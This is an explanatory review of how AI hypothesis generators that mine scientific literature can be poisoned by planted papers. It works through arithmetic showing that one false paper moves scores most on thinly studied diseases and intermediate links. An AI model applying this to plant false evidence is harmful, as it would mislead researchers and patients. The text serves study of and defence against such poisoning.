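# Poisoning of AI hypothesis generators where scientific evidence is thin

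## How software draws hypotheses from published research

Software that proposes scientific hypotheses from published papers is easiest to mislead on subjects with few genuine papers, and those subjects supply a large share of the new hypotheses. Researchers have only partly tested this claim, and judging it requires some knowledge of how the software gets from millions of papers to a short list of ideas.

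A hypothesis generator is any system that proposes untested scientific claims from published material. Some generators produce a single declarative sentence. Wu and Rajtmajer found in *What Are Research Hypotheses?* (2025) that others write something closer to a research proposal, with a rationale and an experimental design. Most of the work is in medicine, and much of it concerns drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs.

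### The fish oil case

The field began with Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In 1986 he argued that the scientific literature contains "undiscovered public knowledge". Two published findings can together imply a conclusion that nobody has published, because the specialists who read one set of papers never read the other. Swanson called such sets of papers "complementary but disjoint". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists several pairs he later found, including magnesium and migraine.

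Swanson's first pair began with Raynaud's syndrome (A), a disorder in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes constrict too much in the cold. From the titles of papers on it, he noticed that patients tended to have unusually viscous blood, platelets (the cell fragments that begin a clot) that clumped too readily, and overreactive blood vessels. Blood viscosity, platelet aggregation and vascular reactivity are the B terms. Papers on these subjects that did not concern Raynaud's led him to a separate literature on dietary fish oil (C). Fish oil contains a fatty acid, EPA, that lowers blood viscosity and makes platelets less likely to clump, and researchers had reported that it also made blood vessels less reactive.

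So both halves of the argument were in print, but the link from A to C was missing. Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019) point out in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* that the papers in the two sets neither mentioned nor cited one another. Swanson himself concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He later reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) that a controlled trial in 32 patients had given the idea some support. Developers have since reused the case to test new software.

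This pattern is now called the ABC model. If some papers link A to B and others link B to C, then A and C may be related even though no paper connects them. Finding unreported connections this way is called literature-based discovery. The inference is a guess, and it worked for Swanson because Raynaud's is associated with high blood viscosity and fish oil lowers it. A program that records only which terms occur together does not capture the direction of these effects, so it would make the same proposal if fish oil thickened the blood.

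Even the field's best-known success relied partly on a small literature. According to *EpiphaNet*, the Raynaud's side of the argument came from "a few reports" of viscous blood and stiff red cells.

Literature-based discovery has two modes. In open discovery, which produces hypotheses, the user supplies only A, and the software looks for B terms linked to A and then for C terms linked to those. In closed discovery, which examines hypotheses, the user supplies both A and C, and the software looks for B terms that might connect them. Accounts differ on which mode Swanson used. *EpiphaNet* describes him as starting from Raynaud's and searching outward, while *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* says he did not use the open model at all. Open discovery is more exposed to manipulation, since a false link can bring a drug to the attention of a user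 who never asked about it.

Open discovery also produces far too many candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure* ranked possible partners for Raynaud's by the number of links they shared with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used a different set-up, in which fish oil ranked 128th with all 1,852 linking terms and 45th after filters cut the terms to 47. People see little beyond the top of the list, so the ranking determines which hypotheses they consider.

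### From one paper to a ranked list

Modern systems replace Swanson's reading of titles with a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are concepts such as drugs and diseases and whose links are relations extracted from papers. *DrugReX* (Huang, Paek and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from end to end. The system draws on 30 million titles and abstracts and 5.6 million full-text articles. Suppose one of these articles reports that phenserine, an experimental drug, lowers the level of amyloid-beta, the protein fragment that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The system processes the article in five steps.

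1. A program called SemRep, which works from hand-written rules, finds the concepts in each sentence and matches them to entries in a standard medical vocabulary. Different names for the same drug then count as one node.
2. SemRep extracts the relation between the concepts, in this case that phenserine inhibits amyloid-beta. Across the whole collection this step gave more than 100 million relations. A language model trained on examples that experts had checked then removed those it classed as misreadings. Its accuracy score was 0.808 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so some errors stay in.
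3. The relation becomes a link in the graph, which ended up with 282,000 concepts and 25 million relations from 66 million sentences. Huang and colleagues took out general terms such as "disease", and they also took out every negated relation.
4. An algorithm learns an embedding for each concept, a list of numbers that stands for it. The algorithm they chose, TransE, adjusts the lists until the drug's numbers plus the relation's numbers land close to the numbers of whatever sits at the other end of the link. Concepts with similar links end up with similar lists.
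5. The software scores every pairing of 48,461 drugs with 35,616 diseases, about 1.7 billion in all, whether or not any paper connects the two. Scoring the pairs that have no recorded link is called link prediction, and the high scorers among them are the new hypotheses.

Leaving out negated relations kept contradictions out of the graph, but it also means that a paper reporting that phenserine does *not* inhibit amyloid-beta would leave the graph unchanged. A false link would therefore remain even after it was refuted, unless somebody removed the paper it came from.

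The final score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how well the embeddings fit the statement that the drug treats the disease. The second measures how closely the drug resembles those the graph lists as treatments for the disease, and the third measures how closely the disease resembles others the drug already treats. If the graph lists no treatment for the disease, the second number can't be calculated, and the software averages the remaining numbers.

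Those gaps can matter a good deal. Thalidomide won approval in July 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt the graph from papers published before that date, about half of all drug–disease pairs scored higher than thalidomide and this complication. With a cutoff four years earlier, only 0.35 percent did. They traced the difference to the two similarity scores, which were low in the 1998 graph and missing from the smaller one, leaving only a strong first number. Zidovudine for HIV moved the other way, dropping from the top 1 percent of pairs to the top 15 percent with four fewer years of papers. Two drugs prove little, but even without any planted papers, both ranks changed greatly when the graph was built from a smaller literature.

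Other graphs carry a measure of confidence on each link. Sosa, Derry and colleagues (2020), in *A Literature-Based Knowledge Graph Embedding Method for Identifying Drug Repurposing Opportunities*, used a graph drawn from about 28.6 million abstracts, in which the statement that metformin treats type 2 diabetes has a confidence of 0.999 out of 1. They gave each concept and each relation 128 numbers and scored a statement by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up:

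score = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + h₁₂₈r₁₂₈t₁₂₈

The letter h stands for the drug, r for the relation "treats" and t for the disease. Training adjusts the numbers until the rescaled score is close to the recorded confidence for links in the graph and close to zero for random pairs. The software can then use the same sum to score any pair that has no link.

Sosa and colleagues' 30 best new candidates for rare diseases included acetazolamide, a glaucoma drug, for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the motor nerves. The chain of links they found that best explained this candidate was that acetazolamide treats glaucoma (confidence 0.937), mutations in a gene called OPTN can cause glaucoma (0.904), and mutations in OPTN can also cause ALS (0.906). All three links have strong support, but the conclusion is wrong because acetazolamide does not act on OPTN. The literature even suggested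 that the drug might do harm. Because a hypothesis generator can make such mistakes using entirely honest papers, it is harder to recognise a dishonest paper from the hypotheses it leads to.

### Systems that use language models

A large language model can do the same job without a graph. It trains on a large amount of scientific text, and nobody can easily trace which paper contributed what. When given a question, it retrieves papers on that question. It generates candidate hypotheses from both the training text and the retrieved papers, and a language model also ranks them.

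In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a system of the same name from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse. They gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a leading cause of blindness. Robin searched 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms to test in the laboratory. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked highest the idea of helping cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear debris. Robin then searched about 400 papers and proposed 30 candidate drugs. It wrote a detailed report on each, and a language model ranked the drugs in a tournament, partly on the quality of the supporting literature. The researchers tested the top five. One compound, Y-27632, led them in a further round to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan that nobody had proposed for this disease.

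Ghareeb and colleagues then checked where the idea for Y-27632 had come from. Their literature search contained a single paper showing that the compound improves debris clearance in sluggish cells from human donors. That paper was genuine, and the laboratory work supported its finding. One paper can therefore be enough to take a hypothesis through search, generation and ranking to laboratory testing. The Robin experiments did not test whether a forged paper in its place would have got as far.

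Google's Co-Scientist divides the work among several agents, each a copy of the Gemini model with its own role, such as generating, reviewing or ranking hypotheses. The hypotheses compete in a tournament and receive ratings like those of chess players. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving the reviewing agent access to outside search tools stopped the system from inventing hypotheses that looked new but were implausible. Retrieval therefore guards against a model's inventions, but it is also how a planted paper would enter the system. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes similar systems in materials science and biology that use a language model for both proposing and judging.

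Software can also combine the graph with a language model. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 explain why each of ten candidate drugs might treat dementia, using up to 50 sentences from the papers behind the graph. Experts rated these explanations 3.7 out of 5 on average, against 2.2 for GPT-4 without the sentences. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of sentences about unrelated drugs and diseases, 99.3 percent of the sentences GPT-4 cited were still relevant. This is good protection against irrelevant text, but a planted paper would be written to be relevant.

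### Poisoning and pollution

Poisoning is the deliberate addition of false material to the sources that a system learns from or retrieves. Pollution is unreliable material that entered those sources for another reason, such as an honest mistake or a paper fabricated to lengthen a list of publications. A false link has the same effect on the graph either way. But a poisoner can choose a target with very little genuine evidence to overcome, while pollution occurs wherever bad papers happen to appear.

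The most likely poisoner is someone who stands to profit from the software's rankings. A company might want the software to suggest its drug for a new disease so that other laboratories would pay to test it. Researchers simulated this kind of promotion with false abstracts in the Scorpius experiment. A supplement seller could use a respectable-looking prediction in advertising, and a competitor might want to link a rival's compound to a dangerous side effect. These motives are conjecture and don't indicate how often anyone attempts poisoning.

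An attacker's access to documents matters as much as the attacker's goal. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports attacks on question-answering software that builds a knowledge graph from a collection of documents. Changing 48 of 94,496 words steered chosen answers in 93.1 percent of attempts, so very little text can corrupt a graph at the extraction step. However, those attacks rewrote documents that were already in the collection and trusted by its users. Someone who submits papers to journals or preprint servers cannot edit what others have written and has to outweigh it by adding new papers.

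### Two kinds of thin evidence, and a claim in two parts

Support is the number of genuine papers behind a link or about a concept. The lower the support, the less evidence poisoning has to outweigh. Support is low for sparse links and sparse concepts. A sparse link is a pair of concepts that few or no papers connect, even if each concept is well studied. A sparse concept, such as a rare disease or a new drug, is one that few papers mention.

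Gottweis and colleagues told Co-Scientist to find drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia that had no earlier preclinical evidence for that use. Leukaemia has an enormous literature, but its link to one of the proposed drugs, a compound called KIRA6, was sparse. KIRA6 had no recorded connection with the disease, although the system's novelty review included earlier work on the protein that KIRA6 blocks. In the laboratory, KIRA6 inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at about an eighteenth of the dose needed to inhibit non-cancerous control cells. The other two drugs the team tested in that round had little effect.

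Rare diseases are the standard example of a sparse concept. Sosa and colleagues could match only 2,779 of an estimated 7,000 rare diseases to their graph. Many of those were linked only to genes, so removing the genes also removed these diseases from the network the researchers were using.

When two concepts are well studied, their embeddings are based on thousands of genuine papers, so one false paper can shift them only slightly, even if it is the first to connect the two. When a concept has been studied little, the false paper may be a sizeable part of the system's data on it. This expectation is based on how the software works and needs to be tested by measurement.

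The claim therefore has two parts that need separate tests. The first is that manipulation gets easier as support falls. Researchers can test this by adding false papers about pairs with different amounts of support and counting how many it takes to lift each pair to the top of a ranking. The second is that new hypotheses come disproportionately from low-support regions. Researchers can test this by comparing the support behind the hypotheses a system proposes with the support behind all those it could have proposed. If only the first part holds, the pairs that are easiest to manipulate are mostly ones nobody is examining, and if only the second holds, thinly studied subjects are no easier to manipulate than others.

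Hypothesis generators favour sparse links almost by definition, because a hypothesis that many papers already state is not new. It is an open question whether they also favour thin evidence about the concepts at either end and the intermediate links that join them, like the few reports of viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. There is some reason to doubt that they do. Thilakaratne and colleagues complain that most systems built on the ABC model rank candidates by similarity and so detect only incremental discoveries, which would tend to keep them close to well-studied topics.

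## Why the search for new ideas leads to thinly studied subjects

A hypothesis generator's preference for sparse links shows very little about which subjects it favours, because almost every possible pair of concepts is a sparse link. Hetionet, a public medical graph described in *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Bonner, Kirik and colleagues, 2021), has about 47,000 concepts and 2.2 million links. Those concepts could form 1.1 billion pairs, so about 99.8 percent of pairs have no link. The support for the concepts themselves and for the intermediate links is more informative.

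### Novelty filters and rarity weights

The simplest way to make a system look for new ideas is to delete every pair that a paper has already reported. Language-model systems often get the same instruction in words. Wu and Rajtmajer describe the task as finding new relationships or gaps in existing knowledge, and one system they cover, SciAgents, includes a section on novelty in each proposal.

If a false paper states outright that a drug treats a disease, a strict novelty filter will class the pair as known and drop it. But false evidence about an intermediate link between the drug and the disease would leave the pair on the list. Software that ranks known and unknown pairs together lacks this protection against direct false claims.

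A second choice is to give common terms less weight, because otherwise words that occur everywhere fill the top of the list. *Using Literature Based Discovery to Gain Insights Into the Metabolomic Processes* describes a search that began with cardiac arrest and 19 molecules from blood chemistry. The highest-ranked term was cardiac arrest itself, and the second was "disease, NOS" (not otherwise specified), which is too general to be useful.

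The usual remedy is to multiply a term's count by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the term. *Outlier Detection in Cross-Context Link Discovery for Creative Literature Mining* (Petrič, Cestnik and colleagues, 2010) uses this weight to compare documents. In its collection of 15,243 abstracts, a term found in 15 of them would get a weight of 6.9, and a term found in 1,500 would get 2.3. A term that is rare because researchers have neglected it gets the same weight as an equally rare term that is a mistake.

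Some evidence suggests that useful connections lie in thinly studied areas. According to *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling*, Stegmann and Grohmann grouped the terms in two separate literatures into clusters. The promising intermediate terms tended to be in clusters whose terms were weakly connected to each other and to the other clusters.

### Starting from rare terms

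Petrič and colleagues developed RaJoLink, a method that starts with information that rarely appears in a field's papers. They reason that researchers have probably already dealt with information that appears often, whereas few will know of something that appears once. In *Developing a Deeper Understanding of Autism*, Macedoni-Lukšič, Petrič and colleagues (2011) applied the method to 214 full-text articles on autism.

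1. **Rare terms.** The software listed every term that appeared in only one of the 214 articles, which gave about 2,000 terms. The researchers narrowed the list to proteins and related molecules and chose three: lactoylglutathione, synaptophysin and calcium channels.
2. **Joint terms.** The software collected abstracts about each of the three and searched for terms that all three collections shared. From several candidates the researchers picked calcineurin, an enzyme that is widespread in the brain.
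3. **Linking terms.** The software then looked for pairs of papers, one on autism and one on calcineurin, that mentioned the same thing. In one pair, the autism paper reported low levels of Bcl-2, a protein that protects cells from dying, and the other paper reported calcineurin bound to Bcl-2 in the brains of rats and mice.

A second run, on 41 articles about autism and fragile X syndrome, led to NF-kappaB, a protein that regulates immune responses. Macedoni-Lukšič and colleagues found no direct evidence that calcineurin plays a role in autism and called for more research on both candidates.

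A single false paper could put a term on the first list, since one paper is enough to get it there. The later steps are harder to pass, because people chose only three terms out of about 2,000, and calcineurin had to appear in the literature on all three. A fully automatic version would lose the human selection. "Rare" here means rarely mentioned in the 214 articles, a small sample of the 10,821 publications on autism that the team had found. Calcium channels have a large literature of their own.

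### Looking for papers that don't fit

A related method looks for odd documents instead of odd words. Petrič and colleagues had software sort a mix of 9,365 abstracts on autism and 5,878 on calcineurin into two clusters by their wording. Most abstracts were grouped with others on their own subject, but 384 autism abstracts fell in the calcineurin cluster and 1,304 calcineurin abstracts fell in the autism cluster. The team expected these outliers to contain the terms that link the two fields. One of the 384 contained the word "synaptic", which pointed to synaptic plasticity, the process by which connections between nerve cells grow stronger or weaker. In the literature, 37 papers connected synaptic plasticity with autism and 116 connected it with calcineurin.

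Sluban, Juršič and colleagues tested whether outliers are richer in bridging terms in *Exploring the Power of Outliers for Cross-Domain Literature Mining*. They trained three classifiers to tell two literatures apart and collected the documents that at least two of them misclassified. For migraine and magnesium, one of Swanson's pairs, these outliers made up 5 percent of the titles but contained 30 of 43 known bridging terms, compared with an average of 14 in random samples of the same size. For autism and calcineurin, the outliers made up 2 percent of the abstracts and contained 9 of 13 terms, compared with 6 in random samples. The second result is weaker than it looks because the difference is only three terms and the 13 terms came from earlier work with RaJoLink. *Outlier based literature exploration for cross-domain linking* has since used outlier documents to look for connections between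 Alzheimer's disease and gut bacteria.

Sluban and colleagues adapted their classifiers from data-cleaning tools, whose users treat a misclassified item as a likely error. They therefore look for discoveries in the same documents that a data cleaner would throw out. Petrič and colleagues acknowledge that outliers in many data sets are measurement errors, and they rely on an expert to decide which outliers deserve attention. A paper forged to connect two fields would probably stand out in the same way as a genuine one, although neither team tested this.

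### Steering away from other scientists

*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) uses connections between researchers to measure neglect. Its software builds a network from each paper's authors and the materials, drugs and diseases the paper mentions. A drug and a disease are close together in this network if a short chain of papers and shared authors connects them, and far apart if the researchers who know the drug have little contact with those who know the disease.

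The software gives each candidate two scores: plausibility, which is the similarity between the embeddings of the two concepts, learned from the text of earlier papers, and distance in the network of authors. A setting called β, from −1 to 1, controls how the software combines them. At zero, only plausibility counts. Negative values favour candidates close to existing researchers, and positive values favour remote ones. The software then proposes the 50 candidates with the highest combined score.

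Sourati and Evans tried this on three electrical properties of materials and on 400 diseases, using papers published before 2001, and on COVID-19, using papers published before 2020. As β rose, fewer of the proposals appeared in later research, and for 70 percent of the diseases, those that did took longer to appear. For COVID-19, no proposal made with β above 0.4 reached a registered trial during the study.

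An idea that nobody pursued can't be checked against later papers, so Sourati and Evans also calculated theoretical scores. They used physical models for materials, and for diseases they measured how close the drug and disease were in a network of interacting proteins. Such scores were available for 178 of the 404 properties and diseases. On average, the scores did not fall much until β reached about 0.4, and for the cases examined they rose above the average for discoveries that scientists had published. Proposals were most likely to be both promising and outside the reach of current researchers when β was between 0.2 and 0.3.

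This is the best evidence that a generator benefits from moving away from crowded subjects, though it depends on calculated scores rather than laboratory tests. It does not show that the benefit comes from little-studied concepts. Sourati and Evans chose the 400 diseases with the most relevant drugs, so these were mostly well-studied diseases with a missing connection to a particular drug.

Using the network to follow other scientists instead gave predictions of new drug uses that were 43 percent more precise than those of a text-only model. Precision was higher for diseases whose relevant drugs appeared often in the literature (a correlation of 0.74). A developer who wants to score well on a test against later papers therefore has a reason to stay close to well-studied subjects.

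### The pull towards well-studied concepts

Swanson's own discoveries fit this pattern. Sluban and colleagues found 2,425 papers on migraine and 5,633 on magnesium from before 1988, when he published the connection between them. Similarly, when Petrič and colleagues searched a medical database in 2010, they found more than 15,000 papers on autism and more than 7,000 on calcineurin, but none that mentioned both.

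Link prediction has a stronger bias in the same direction. The degree of a node is the number of links it has, and a pair of high-degree nodes is likely to be connected whatever the nodes stand for. Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, measured this by shuffling the links of a network many times while keeping every node's degree the same. The share of shuffled networks in which two nodes are connected is the probability of a link from degree alone. They found a formula that comes close to it:

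P = uv / √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²)

Here u and v are the degrees of the two nodes and m is the total number of links. In a network of 10,000 links, a disease with 50 links and a gene with 100 would have a 45 percent chance of being connected. If the gene had a single link, the chance would be 0.5 percent.

Zietz and colleagues report that factors other than degree, the number of links a node has in a network, often account for only a small part of a predictor's performance. Degree partly reflects how much attention researchers have given a subject. In protein networks built from individual studies, genes that appear in more publications have more links. This relationship almost disappears in a network from a systematic screen that tested proteins regardless of interest in them.

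Bonner and colleagues measured the effect on rankings by training TransE, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues used for drug repurposing, to predict which genes in Hetionet are associated with each of 137 diseases. For every disease, genes with more links tended to score higher. One gene, UBC, ranked in the top 100 for all 137, although Hetionet links it to only one disease. UBC makes a protein that cells use to mark other proteins for destruction, so it has almost 10,000 links, nearly all to other genes. In another graph, where UBC did not have an exceptional number of links, it ranked between 232nd and 3,329th for the five diseases the team compared.

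Bonner and colleagues also hid some true links and checked whether the software could recover them. It ranked the right gene in the top ten 11.8 percent of the time when that gene had more than 1,000 links, but 1.2 percent of the time when that gene had fewer than 200. Four other algorithms also gave higher scores to genes with more links. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) still describes the bias as common and a serious problem in medical graphs.

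Bonner and colleagues found that the software gave some genes low scores for association with melanoma or Parkinson's disease even though each gene's only link in the graph was to that same disease, recording a change in the gene's activity. A single planted link might do equally little for an obscure gene. But the team also added random links to other concepts for TRG, a gene with one link that ranked last for both breast cancer and a rare eye disease. The added links had no biological meaning, and none went to the disease being ranked. With enough of them, TRG rose to near the top of the ranking for both diseases.

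The standard test of link predictors encourages this bias. In the test, software must distinguish real links from random unconnected pairs, and a node with 100 links is 100 times as likely to appear in a randomly chosen link as a node with one. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, tested a method that scores a pair only by multiplying the two nodes' degrees, or numbers of links. Across 90 networks from many fields, it scored the real link above the unconnected pair 83 percent of the time, ranking 13th of 26 methods. When they chose unconnected pairs whose degrees matched those of the real links, the method fell to 54 percent, close to guessing, and ranked last.

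Developers can correct for degree. *Pseudo-Riemannian Embedding Models for Multi-Relational Graph Representations* (2022) splits each prediction into a part that correlates with degree (0.69 in Hetionet) and a part that hardly does (−0.05), so users can give the first part less weight. Doing so makes predictions more specific to the disease, but it also ranks little-studied genes higher, and these genes have less genuine evidence to outweigh a false paper.

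### What successful science looks like

Research on how scientists combine ideas also gives reason to doubt that new ideas come mostly from obscure places. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) measured how unusual the combinations of earlier work were in each of 17.9 million papers. The papers with the greatest impact drew mostly on very conventional combinations but included a few unusual ones. Such papers were twice as likely as others to be highly cited.

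*How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* scores each pair of sources cited in a paper by how much more often the pair occurs than chance would predict. A score below zero means the pair is unusual. In the 1980s and 1990s, the median score was below zero in fewer than 4 percent of papers and above 64 in more than half. Even the tenth-percentile score, which reflects a paper's more unusual pairs, was below zero in only 41 percent of papers.

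These figures describe what people write and cite, and citations do not show that a claim is true. An unusual pair can also join two famous subjects. Still, the pattern matches Swanson's discoveries, which drew new connections between established findings.

### Where new hypotheses fall

The table separates the support for the concepts from the support for the link between them.

| | Dense link | Sparse link |
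|---|---|---|
| **Both concepts dense** | Metformin and type 2 diabetes | Autism and calcineurin, before RaJoLink connected them |
| **At least one concept sparse** | Fuchs endothelial dystrophy, a rare eye disease, and its known risk genes | Fallopian tube cancer and a gene outside the three that Hetionet links to it |

"Dense" must have a looser meaning in the lower left cell. A disease with few papers can't have a link that many papers study, but most of its papers may concern the same gene.

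Most of the new hypotheses described so far belong in the upper right cell, where both concepts have a substantial literature and only the connection between them is missing. Hypotheses fall in the lower right cell mainly when a user asks about a rare disease, as Sosa and colleagues did. The software then has to rank something first, however little evidence it has. Methods that reward rarity or correct for degree can also produce hypotheses in this cell.

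The second half of the claim therefore holds for links but is doubtful for concepts. This conclusion rests on individual cases and on the measurements of degree, because none of these studies compared the number of papers behind a system's proposals with the number behind all the proposals it could have made. In the upper right cell, the weakest point is often an intermediate link. More than 15,000 papers covered autism, but only 37 connected it with synaptic plasticity. Each of the rare terms that led RaJoLink to calcineurin came from a single article in its sample.

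## How far one false paper moves a score

For three common kinds of score, simple arithmetic confirms that a false paper counts for more in a small literature. Genuine papers on each concept dilute its effect on some scores, while genuine papers on the link between the concepts dilute its effect on others. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, not measured.

### Counting shared mentions

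Many generators score a link by how often two terms appear in the same abstracts. Developers often correct for how common each term is by using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed as a measure of how strongly two words are associated. It compares the number of shared abstracts with the number that chance would produce:

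PMI = log₂(N × n_ac / (n_a × n_c))

N is the number of abstracts in the collection, n_a is the number that mention A, n_c is the number that mention C, and n_ac is the number that mention both. A score of 0 means that A and C appear together as often as chance predicts, and each extra point, or bit, means they appear together twice as often relative to chance.

Suppose the collection has a million abstracts, 1,000 of which mention a drug, C. A rare disease, A, has ten abstracts, none of which mentions C, so the pair has no score. One false abstract that mentions both would give the pair a score of about 6.5 bits, or 90 times the chance rate. If A is instead a common disease with 10,000 abstracts, ten of which mention C, the score is 0 because chance predicts exactly ten. One false abstract would then raise the score to only about 0.14 bits. The same arithmetic applies to an intermediate link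 between A and B, which a novelty filter would leave in place.

More false papers could not fully close this gap, because each one also adds to n_a and n_c. The common disease's score would peak at about 5.9 bits, after roughly 3,200 false abstracts, and then fall.

The rare disease is easy to promote because of its rarity, not because the link is new. Even if no genuine abstract had mentioned the common disease together with C, one false abstract would give the pair a score of −3.3 bits, far below chance. By this measure, a single false paper does little to raise the score of a direct link between two well-studied concepts, which is the kind most new hypotheses propose. It can raise the score of an intermediate link more if the intermediate term is rare.

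Jonathan Wren used the same ratio without the logarithm. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, he reported that the terms most strongly associated with capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, tended to appear in few records. He acknowledged that rare associations might score very highly and hoped that combining many scores would reduce the problem.

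To score an unreported pair, Wren took the lower of the two ratios on each path from A through B to C and averaged these over all the B terms. A false link therefore cannot raise a path's score above the ratio of its weaker link. When he averaged the two ratios on each path instead, some rare terms outscored the starting term. He also tested the method on a network of ordinary dictionary words, where most associations should be accidental. There, pairs with few shared terms had higher average scores, and their scores varied more.

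*Biomedical Discovery Acceleration, with Applications to Craniofacial Development* describes software that links two genes if their shared mentions make up more than half of all mentions of the less-mentioned gene. If that gene has ten genuine mentions and shares none of them, it would take 11 false papers mentioning both genes to create a link, or 10,001 if it has 10,000 genuine mentions.

### Updating an estimate

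Another approach is to estimate what share of the evidence on a link supports it. The calculation starts from a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing any papers, and each paper then adjusts the estimate. A uniform prior treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s supporting papers and m contradicting ones, the estimate is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + m)

If two genuine papers contradict the link and none supports it, the estimate is 0.25. Three false supporting papers raise it to 0.57. If 200 genuine papers contradict the link, the same three raise the estimate only from 0.005 to 0.02. The estimate exceeds one half only if the false papers outnumber the genuine ones that contradict the link.

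The number of papers on the link determines how far false papers move this estimate. If nobody has studied the link, three false papers raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, whether the disease has ten papers or 10,000. A generator that scored links this way would be vulnerable on new combinations of well-studied concepts, where PMI gives some protection.

Contradicting papers also help only if the software counts them. If the graph leaves out negated relations, like the one Huang and colleagues built, one false paper would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 even if 200 papers contradicted it.

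### Averages and the pull of one example

Many learned scores behave roughly like a regularised average, which is an average with an added pull towards a default value. Let n be the number of data points and let λ be the strength of the pull, measured in data points. Adding one new point, x, shifts the estimate by

(x − old estimate) / (n + 1 + λ)

The numerator is the distance between the new point and the current estimate, and the denominator is how much evidence supports that estimate. If the current estimate is 0, the false paper has a value of 1 and λ is 1, the estimate moves by 0.25 when there are two genuine papers and by 0.005 when there are 200. The belief-updating example uses the same formula, with a default of 0.5 and a λ of 2.

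An estimator's breakdown point is the share of bad data it can tolerate before that data can push the result anywhere. For an ordinary average it is zero, because one sufficiently extreme value can move the average any distance. A median tolerates any share below one half, so it stays within the range of the genuine results when someone adds three false results to four genuine ones, or 399 to 400. An attacker therefore needs far fewer false papers to exceed that share in a small literature. Limiting every paper's value to between 0 and 1 also limits the damage one paper can do, because it rules out extreme values.

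A model with millions of parameters has no single average to inspect. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical tool to such models. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without retraining it. For one added example, the estimate is

change in parameters ≈ −(1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

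Here g is the gradient, or how the model's error on the new example changes as the parameters change. H describes how sharply the average error on the existing examples rises when the parameters move away from their current values. If it rises steeply, the new example moves the parameters less. Koh and Liang point out that an example has more influence when it pushes the parameters in a direction in which the other examples vary little, and that examples the model fits badly can dominate. In their tests on handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the effect of removing an example and retraining a simple classifier.

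For the regularised average, the influence function gives (x − old estimate) / (n + λ), which is almost exact when n is large but less reliable when n is small. With two genuine papers and the values used above, it predicts that one false paper will shift the average by 0.33, when the actual shift is 0.25. For three false papers it predicts 1.0, when the actual shift is 0.5. With 200 genuine papers the error is below 2 percent. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) makes the same point about groups of examples in general and adds a correction term. Influence functions are therefore least reliable for finding planted papers on thinly studied subjects.

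### Why few links hold an embedding loosely

The same reasoning applies to the embeddings in a knowledge graph. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, derived an approximate formula for how far a concept's embedding moves when someone adds one false link to it:

change in embedding ≈ (1 − φ) × (Hₒ + φ(1 − φ)zᵀz)⁻¹ × zᵀ

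The list of numbers z combines the relation with the concept at the other end of the link, and zᵀ is the same list written as a column. The model gave the false link a probability of φ beforehand, so 1 − φ measures how much the link conflicts with what the model had learned. Hₒ is the resistance from the existing training examples that involve the concept.

Each of those examples adds resistance in only one direction. Sosa and colleagues gave every concept 128 numbers, so its embedding could move in 128 independent directions. If a rare disease has three links, they can resist movement in at most three of those directions. In the others, resistance comes only from regularisation and from the unlinked pairs that the software treats as false during training. A disease with thousands of varied links has resistance in many more directions. The number of links is only a rough guide to resistance,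 because a link that the model already predicts with near certainty adds almost none.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the formula on two small graphs. For each of ten targets, they ranked 200 random false links by predicted effect and compared that ranking with the one they got by retraining. The correlations were 0.95 and 0.99. An ordinary influence function reached 0.99 on both graphs, but removing its resistance term lowered the correlation to 0.15 on one and 0.77 on the other. Resistance clearly matters, but neither graph resembles a thin medical literature. The smaller one had 1,592 links among 14 concepts.

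*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that a widely used method for learning embeddings from text in effect compresses a table of PMI scores, shifted by a constant. A rare term's large jump in PMI can therefore carry over into its embedding. In versions of the table that replace negative scores with zeros, one false abstract joining two common terms would leave their entry at zero.

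*Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) confirmed by experiment that changing how often words appear together predictably changes the distances between their embeddings. Moving the embeddings of common words required larger additions to the text. GloVe, one of the methods tested, reduces the effect of single mentions by giving more weight to pairs that often appear together. A pair with a count of 16 has eight times the weight of one with a count of one.

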